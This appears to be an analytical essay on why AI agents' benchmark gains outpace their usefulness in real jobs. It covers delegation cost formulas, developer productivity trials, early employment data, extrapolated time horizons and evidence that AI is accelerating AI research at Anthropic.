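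Real projects aren't that tidy, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways. Many freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio that a model has to inspect, so some failures may come from poor perception rather than poor planning. For example, an agent that draws a staircase through a window might still have planned the house well. A freelancer would also normally show the client a draft and fix what the client disliked.

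Vague goals probably explain little of the difference. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness, but don't think high scores would mean AI could do whole digital professions. The Remote Labor Index tests long, complete pieces of work with fairly clear goals. Somebody has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and collected the files, so even a score of 100% would leave the unclear part of a freelancer's job untested.

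Evidence from a much larger set of tasks suggests that agents won't master this kind of work one occupation at a time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from a US government classification of jobs. They found that performance rose gradually across many kinds of work at once, with little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow group of tasks. But they included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, which leaves out the drawings, animations and sound recordings that make up much of the Remote Labor Index.

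## Which work can be automated while the gap lasts

OpenAI's researchers get a lot of use out of agents that fail at more than half of their tasks. Whether an agent saves its user time depends on its success rate, how long the task would take by hand, and how much work it takes to brief the agent and check the result.

### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a task takes a person H hours. Briefing an agent takes b hours and checking its work takes v hours. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails, the person notices and does the whole task by hand. On average, delegating the task takes

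b + v + (1 − p)H

hours of the person's time, compared with H hours without the agent. So delegating saves time when

p > (b + v) / H

| Task | Time by hand | Briefing and checking | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that has a good test | 2 hours | 0.2 hours | 10% |
| Writing a program against a full set of tests | 40 hours | 2 hours | 5% |
| Research project with an unclear goal | 40 hours | 20 hours | 50% |
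| Deciding whether a headline is fair | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |

The hours in this table are invented, but they show that a task's length alone is a poor guide to whether it is worth delegating. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October records puts the success rate of agents working alone at about 13% on 40-hour tasks (a rough figure, since the records stop at eight hours). At that rate, delegating the program would save about three hours on average, while delegating the research project would waste about 15. The headline is the shortest task and the least worth delegating, because checking the agent's verdict requires the editor to read the article and think about whether the headline is fair, which is the whole job.

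The formula understates the value of delegating because it counts a failed attempt as worthless. METR estimated that fixing code that passed its tests but wasn't good enough to accept would take about a third as long as doing the whole task by hand. If every failure were that close to finished, delegating would save time at any success rate, as long as briefing and checking took less than two-thirds of the time the task takes by hand.

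It is too generous in assuming that people catch every failure. Suppose checking misses a share m of the failures, and each of those later costs L hours to put right. The average time becomes

b + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

Take the two-hour bug fix again. If checking misses one failure in ten, and each costs 20 hours because customers have been paying the wrong price for a week, the agent needs a success rate of 53% instead of 10%. If checking misses only one failure in a hundred, it needs 17%. A better test can therefore do as much for the user as a much better agent. (People make mistakes that nobody catches too, so a full comparison would add a similar cost to the work done by hand.)

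### Why a job is harder to automate than its tasks

*Where is my ten minute AGI*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, discusses why AI wasn't already answering the author's email, even though models could write a decent email in seconds. To reply to a message about a possible job, the AI would have to know whether the author wanted the job. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what the author and the recipient had said when they last talked.

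Some of the missing background is easy to supply, for example by giving the AI access to a calendar. But to supply the rest, people might have to record their conversations at work, which raises security and privacy problems. Without such records, someone has to explain the background each time. If an email takes five minutes to write and four to explain, the AI needs a success rate of at least 80% to break even, not counting the time spent checking its work.

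Someone who attends a meeting picks up background there without extra effort, and uses it again in the next email, the budget and the choice of whom to hire. A job's tasks are bundled together in this sense, which is why breaking a job into tiny tasks doesn't make it easy to automate. Epoch AI points out that a system that could do every one-second task could in principle do everything, if people could split all work into one-second pieces. But each piece would depend on the others, and it would be hard to work out which one had spoiled the result.

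Even when some tasks do separate cleanly, the others limit how much faster the whole job gets. If AI makes a share s of the job k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Take a 100-hour project with 70 hours of programming. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, it takes seven hours, but the other 30 hours remain. The project takes 37 hours and is 2.7 times as fast as before.

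| Share of the job AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share is ten times as fast | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Once AI does the programming ten times as fast, further gains in programming add little to the speed of the whole project. Making programming a hundred times as fast would raise the project's overall speedup only from 2.7 times to 3.3 times. Extending the tenfold gain to another 20% of the work would raise it to 5.3 times. So as long as models improve mostly on bounded tasks, each improvement will help less than the last with jobs that also include open-ended tasks.

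A tenfold speed-up is also optimistic for delegated work, because the person still has to brief the AI, check its work and redo the tasks it fails. OpenAI found a success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. At that rate, if briefing and checking take a tenth of the usual task time, the person still spends 64% as much time on these tasks as before. If such tasks make up 70% of a job, the whole job becomes about 1.3 times as fast. At a success rate of 90%, it would become 2.3 times as fast.

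### What happens to the work that is left

Labour economists such as David Autor have long argued that when machines take over part of a job, the tasks left to people become more valuable. In the 100-hour project, someone with good judgement used to spend 70 hours programming and 30 hours deciding what to build. The programming now takes seven hours, which cuts the total to 37, so the same person can make the decisions for 2.7 times as many projects in the same time.

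Whether that person's colleagues keep their jobs depends on how many more projects customers want. If customers want 2.7 times as many, the firm needs as many people as before. If they want only twice as many, it needs about 74% of them. The firm will probably keep the people who can do the remaining 30%, which may not include an employee who mostly fixed bugs.

Firms can also change the remaining work so that agents can do more of it. If a two-hour task takes 0.1 hours to brief and an hour to check, an agent needs a 55% success rate to break even. If the firm then spends 100 hours writing tests and rules that cut the checking to 0.1 hours, the agent needs only a 10% success rate, and the firm recovers its 100 hours after about 111 tasks.

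A company that does 5,000 of these tasks a year would recover the cost in just over a week. A research team that chooses a new question twice a year would need 55 years. So reorganisation should work best on repetitive jobs, including those that now seem to need judgement, because a firm can settle a recurring question once and write down the answer. Epoch AI notes that automation has often required firms to reorganise their work, which is one reason it takes time.

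A firm that divides all its work into checkable pieces may also miss the kind of small lessons that led Scalyr to change its plan. The loss would be very hard to estimate, because a firm doesn't know which ideas it failed to have.

### What trials have measured

People still often cite a trial METR ran in the first half of 2025 as evidence that AI slows programmers down. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. These developers knew their code well and could do many tasks quickly by hand, so there was little time left to save after briefing an AI and checking its output.

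That result applies to tools from early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second trial in February, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

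METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier.

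A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back a few tasks where AI would help most. Suppose a developer submits 80% of their work to a trial, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and AI cuts the time for that work by 4%. If AI would cut the time for the other 20% by 80%, the trial would report a saving of 4%, but the saving across all the work would be about 19%.

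Time had also become difficult to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR described its data as only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up had grown, and it seems right to treat the 18% and 4% figures the same way.

A newer design avoids the problem of chosen tasks by giving every participant the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

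This result compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, and a script's running time is easy to measure. The same people might have gained much less from Fable 5 if they had been deciding which model to train.

Workers tend to estimate larger gains from AI tools than the 2025 and early 2026 trials suggest. In May 2026, METR reported on a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI tools increased the value of their work between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was this large, and its earlier trial had shown that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

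People may also mean different things by "faster". METR distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in value. For example, an analyst might spend four hours of a 40-hour week making four charts. If AI makes charts ten times as fast, the same work takes 36.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.1. But if the analyst still spends four hours on charts and makes 40 of them, that week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.9. The gain in value is somewhere in between, because the fortieth chart is probably worth much less than the first.

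Counts of output exaggerate the gain for the same reason. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done, which is a large gain but much less than eightfold.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

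Experiments are an obvious potential bottleneck in science, because many ideas need them and they take time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast.

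Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises the number of new ideas from 10 to 15, the backlog grows by five a month. The laboratory makes more discoveries only if AI also helps it pick better ideas or test them faster. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists spend substantial time checking AI output, and that their work is shifting towards safer questions.

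These are scientists' own estimates, and 15 of the study's 18 authors are affiliated with Google, which sells AI, or its subsidiary Google DeepMind. But a company that sells AI would not be keen to find complaints about backlogs. Hall likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on work that AI may not yet do very well.

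José Penadés's microbiology team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, according to Google DeepMind, Penadés described the problem to the company's AI agent, Co-Scientist. Within two days it produced five possible explanations. The one it ranked first was the team's unpublished answer, that the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to get into other species.

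Having that idea at the start could have saved the team years. But Penadés knew it was right because the laboratory had already done the experiments. A team starting with the list of five would still have had to test the top one, and perhaps others if the ranking was wrong.

Checking also seems to take more effort where the work needs more expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The messages don't show checking done elsewhere, so a third may understate how often scientists check.

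### Sorting work by the cost of checking

The trials mostly cover programmers and scientists. The table's entries for customer service and management are inferences from the delegation formula, and a firm with unusually good or poor records would sort some of them differently.

| Work | Time by hand | Clarity of the goal | Cost of checking | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug with a failing test | Hours | High | Low | Agent, with a quick review |
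| Rebuilding a program that has thorough tests | Weeks | High | Low | Agent |
| Redesigning a system that has to last ten years | Years | Low | Very high | People, with agents writing code |
| Running an agreed analysis on a set of data | Hours | High | Moderate | Agent, with an expert's review |
| Choosing a research programme | Weeks | Low | Very high | People, with agents finding evidence |
| Refunding a customer under written rules | Minutes | High | Low | Agent, with spot checks |
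| Answering a complaint from a major client | Minutes | Low | High | Person, perhaps using an agent's draft |
| Compiling a weekly budget report | Hours | High | Low | Agent, with a quick review |
| Deciding which product to drop | Weeks | Low | Very high | People |

The time a task takes by hand is a poor predictor of the last column. A refund and a complaint may each take six minutes, but a program can check the refund against the order and the company's rules. The reply to the complaint has to be checked by someone who knows what the client was promised last year and how much the firm can risk annoying them.

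Every occupation in the table includes both well-defined and open-ended work, so "management" or "software" is too broad to call automatable. A manager may hand over the budget report years before the decision about products. Open-ended work can also become better defined. If a firm writes down what it has promised each client, handling complaints becomes more like handling refunds.

Spot checks turn delegation into automation because the firm no longer needs a person for every task, but they require a much more reliable agent. Suppose a refund request takes six minutes by hand and three minutes to check. If the firm checks every request, an agent that needs no briefing saves time when it gets more than half of them right. If the firm checks only one in 20, and each missed mistake takes 30 minutes to sort out with the customer, the agent must get about 80% right to save any time, and about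 88% right to save more time than it would with full checks.

That threshold is one reason agents can help a firm a lot without eliminating any jobs. It also means a modest improvement can have a large effect. Moving from 85% to 95% would let this firm stop checking most requests, cutting staff time per request from nearly four minutes to about a minute and a half.

### Early evidence on jobs

If agents mostly take over bounded tasks, the first workers affected should be those whose jobs consist almost entirely of such tasks. Many of these workers are young. Fairlie and Wu (2026) observe in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that graduates often start out as research analysts, programmers or administrative assistants and do fairly standardised work.

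The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. An August 2026 revision with data up to June put the relative decline at 19% and found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

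The 19% gap compares young people's employment in more exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put employment in the exposed occupations at 89. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little came from more people leaving. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

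One would expect that last pattern if AI were responsible. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they allowed for education. Some of the trends had also begun before generative AI, and the gap was larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators and don't present them as estimates of AI's effect.

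French data look similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reported that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer people were also leaving permanent jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

Fairlie and Wu did not find the effect in unemployment. They used a monthly US government survey to compare recent graduates in June to August 2026 with those of the previous four years. Unemployment is always high for this group in summer, but it was not unusually high in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change the conclusion.

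Both results can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager adds to the gap in the payroll data but isn't unemployed. The survey could also have missed a small increase in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work. Remote jobs are the easiest for an agent to reach, but they are also the easiest for employers to move to another country.

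Asking workers directly gives a much smaller number. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. That 3% is fewer than 40 people, and workers may not know why an employer let them go. The survey also can't count jobs that firms decided not to advertise, which account for most of the change according to the payroll data.

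Many firms also cut hiring first when they expect to need fewer people for any reason. Young programmers would therefore suffer before experienced ones if demand for software fell, with or without AI, or if managers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work next year. The payroll figures alone can't separate these explanations. It would help to know whether agents or senior staff now do the work that the missing juniors would have done, or whether nobody does.

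Fairlie and Wu note that automating entry-level tasks can take away the chance to build experience. Firms may later lack the experienced people they need to check an agent's work when no test can.

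## How soon the gap might close

How long firms will need experienced people to check agents' work depends on how soon agents can handle open-ended work themselves. The simplest estimate extends METR's trend in time horizons, though that trend comes almost entirely from checkable tasks.

### Extending the trend

Suppose the best agents now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long, so the horizon has to double log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, the latest estimate from Kinniment and colleagues, that would take about 20 months, until August 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 40 months, until spring 2030.

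The 40-hour horizon is a round number used for illustration, but an error in it matters less than an error in how fast the horizon doubles. If the horizon is already 80 hours, it reaches a work-year only one doubling sooner.

The dates are later if AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks. If the gap stays at the ratio of 33 that Naam calculated, the delay is five doublings, or about 18 months at the faster pace. If the true ratio is between 2 and 7, the delay is four to ten months.

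| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long benchmark task, 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Year-long benchmark task, 80% success | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| Year-long real task, 50% success, constant 33-fold gap | 10.7 | 38 months | 75 months |

The second row assumes that success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. The third row applies Naam's ratio to a 50% horizon, although that ratio is for 80% success.

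Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would be worse for forecasters than a large but constant gap. If horizons double every 3.6 months on benchmarks and every five months on real work, a 33-fold gap will grow to 100-fold by the time agents can do year-long benchmark tasks. To correct for a growing gap, a forecaster has to know how fast real-work horizons are growing. But a forecaster who knows that can extend the real-work trend directly and doesn't need the benchmark trend.

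A crude extrapolation from OpenAI's records has the 50% horizon on delegated tasks reaching one work-year at the end of 2030. The curve fitted to those records gave a horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months, and a work-year is 9.8 doublings from there. Changing the underlying success rates by one percentage point moves the date to anywhere between mid-2029 and mid-2033. The extrapolation also extends a trend from tasks of at most eight hours to tasks 250 times as long.

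Horizons could also grow faster than the trend once tasks become long enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in early 2026 that most year-long software projects consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. Projects like Scalyr would be especially hard to divide.

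### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks like METR's would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher because progress seemed to be speeding up.

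Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. Within weeks, Cotra withdrew the forecast as far too low and guessed over 100 hours instead.

At the latest growth rate, the horizon would have risen from 12 hours in February to about 80 in December, or to between 36 and 450 given the uncertainty in the starting figure. Naam's converted estimate for the leading models on 1 September was 26.7 hours at 80% success. That implies a 50% horizon of more than 200 hours if success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6. Both figures are extrapolations, but the January guess looks too low compared with either, and the revised guess looks reasonable.

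Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In August 2026, the most aggressive model-based forecast from the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now think the speed-up is that large. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

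The AI Futures Project, however, overestimated progress on delegated work. Its *AI 2027* scenario projected far longer horizons than Naam found in companies' records. So a forecaster who was too cautious about benchmarks this year was not necessarily too cautious about jobs.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

The gap matters most in AI research, because agents that could do all of it would help build better agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of whether this feedback has begun. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay for the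 study.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

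The figure of 1.9 depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Treating the benchmarks differently gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

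It is even harder to check how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The finding also concerns well-specified tasks. If progress on those tasks has doubled in speed and progress on judgement hasn't, the gap between the two has been growing faster than before. The assessment is good evidence that agents help researchers a great deal, but it isn't evidence that they are catching up at the open-ended part of research.

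In observations dated 23 September, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but it was not certain. Such judgements now depend heavily on information from the model's developer. When the earlier Mythos 5 was tested in June, METR's hardest software tasks were no longer enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might "imminently" cross this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees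 that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra didn't work on METR's assessment and hasn't seen its redacted parts.

AI improves because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of each unit of it. Faster research speeds up only the improvement in methods. If the two sources normally contribute half each, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size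 of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better methods, in turn, come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also use computing power. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments doesn't change, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

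The last step accounts for the fact that ideas become harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's progress had already been faster for months, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold, but calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

In this calculation, a tenfold gain means that every researcher gets ten days to think, type and read for each calendar day. That is much more useful than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way.

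The result is very sensitive to the first number. These figures assume equal contributions from methods and computing power, and leave out the allowance for harder ideas:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in finding methods | Gain in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |

If AI accounts for 80% of METR's acceleration, the estimate of 1.9 roughly matches the middle row, and the estimate of 1.4, which includes all companies' models, roughly matches the top row.

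Other conversions give smaller gains. Kwa (2026) used a formula that gives labour slightly more weight and has no separate step for training compute or harder ideas. Under that formula, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's best guess was that a fourfold gain in labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

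The staff's reports are weak support for the tenfold figure. In March, the median answer in Anthropic's own survey was a fourfold gain in output, while Greenblatt's low-confidence guess at the real gain in labour was about 1.55. If staff overestimate the current gain by the same proportion, twelvefold becomes a little under fivefold. (Greenblatt's guesses have also turned out too low this year.)

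Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt a tenfold speedup. Researchers can't work ten times as fast if more than a tenth of their work still takes as long as it used to. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August. Even if that part had taken no time, people would have had to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to work ten times as fast overall. A speedup that large is hard to reconcile with the agents' weak research judgement, unless researchers can make up for poor choices by testing far more ideas. A gain of three to six times seems more plausible, and would still be very large.

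### What different forecasters expect

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, because faster researchers build better AI, which makes them faster again. What Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In early 2026, Cotra had a much longer timeline and thought full automation of AI research was far more likely over the next three to five years than in that year.

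Lifland and colleagues have also changed their forecasts, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

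The forecasters used several methods, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. METR's assessment was the biggest single influence, and several methods extend trends in data from Anthropic, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, AI equalled a median researcher's "research taste" in September 2026 in the typical run. That is hard to reconcile with AI models' poor results on *TASTE*. Either that test misses something important or the explanation for the acceleration in the forecasters' model is wrong.

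The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier this year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

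Patel accepts that the recent results in mathematics mostly come from its checkable parts, and quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions. But AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems without that ability. Patel also argues that asking such questions matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of proved conjectures can leave them unsatisfied. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can use the method without knowing why it works.

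Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main disagreement is whether better software alone can drive an enormous acceleration. In that scenario, a company's AI would keep finding ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that this would continue through many orders of magnitude, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

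The difference between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates their disagreement, because full automation is a broader target than automating AI research. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Naam's case for a slower pace rests on the records of delegated work, which show agents often failing at an AI company's own research. Cotra and Lifland and colleagues expect agents to take over that research first. But agents that often fail can still speed people up a great deal, so both sides could be right about the present and still disagree about how soon agents will replace them.

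### What the disagreement comes down to

These forecasters disagree partly about whether skill at checkable work carries over to judgement. If judgement improves at the same rate from a lower level, a few years of fast progress would let AI do most office work. If little carries over, agents could complete year-long programming tasks and still choose poor research questions. Neither Claude's gains in robotics nor the few repeated measurements on judgement tasks settle this.

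People also disagree about how much it matters that agents learn so little on the job. In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo predicted that once AI had automated AI research, limitations such as its need for far more data than people need would "melt away". This requires agents to be able to do AI research before they can learn as people do. They might manage it, because research projects in the field often last only a few months and leave detailed records. Jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge built up over years would not be automated until that research had produced agents that learn better, so people might keep doing them for some time after AI research had changed completely.

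The timing also depends on whether research can advance through checkable steps alone. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already identified one of its central ideas. An agent that kept combining known ideas and testing the results might find many similar improvements without unusual insight.

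A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the decisive test is a large training run, and a company can afford few of those. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, ten of which would work at full scale, and the company can afford ten large runs. If it picks ten ideas at random, it has about a 10% chance of including at least one that works. Suppose instead that the agents first test every idea on a small model, and that this test passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. About 108 ideas pass, nine of them good, and ten picked at random from those have about a 60% chance of including at least one good idea.

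Good judgement would raise that chance by picking the most promising of the 108, and a better small test would raise it too. If the test passed only 1% of the bad ideas, about 19 ideas would be left, nearly half of them good, and ten random picks would almost certainly include at least one that works. Agents with poor judgement could then make rapid progress. If small tests are usually misleading, the company still needs someone who can tell which ideas deserve a large run. Anthropic has data that bear on this, but Mowshowitz notes that it redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.
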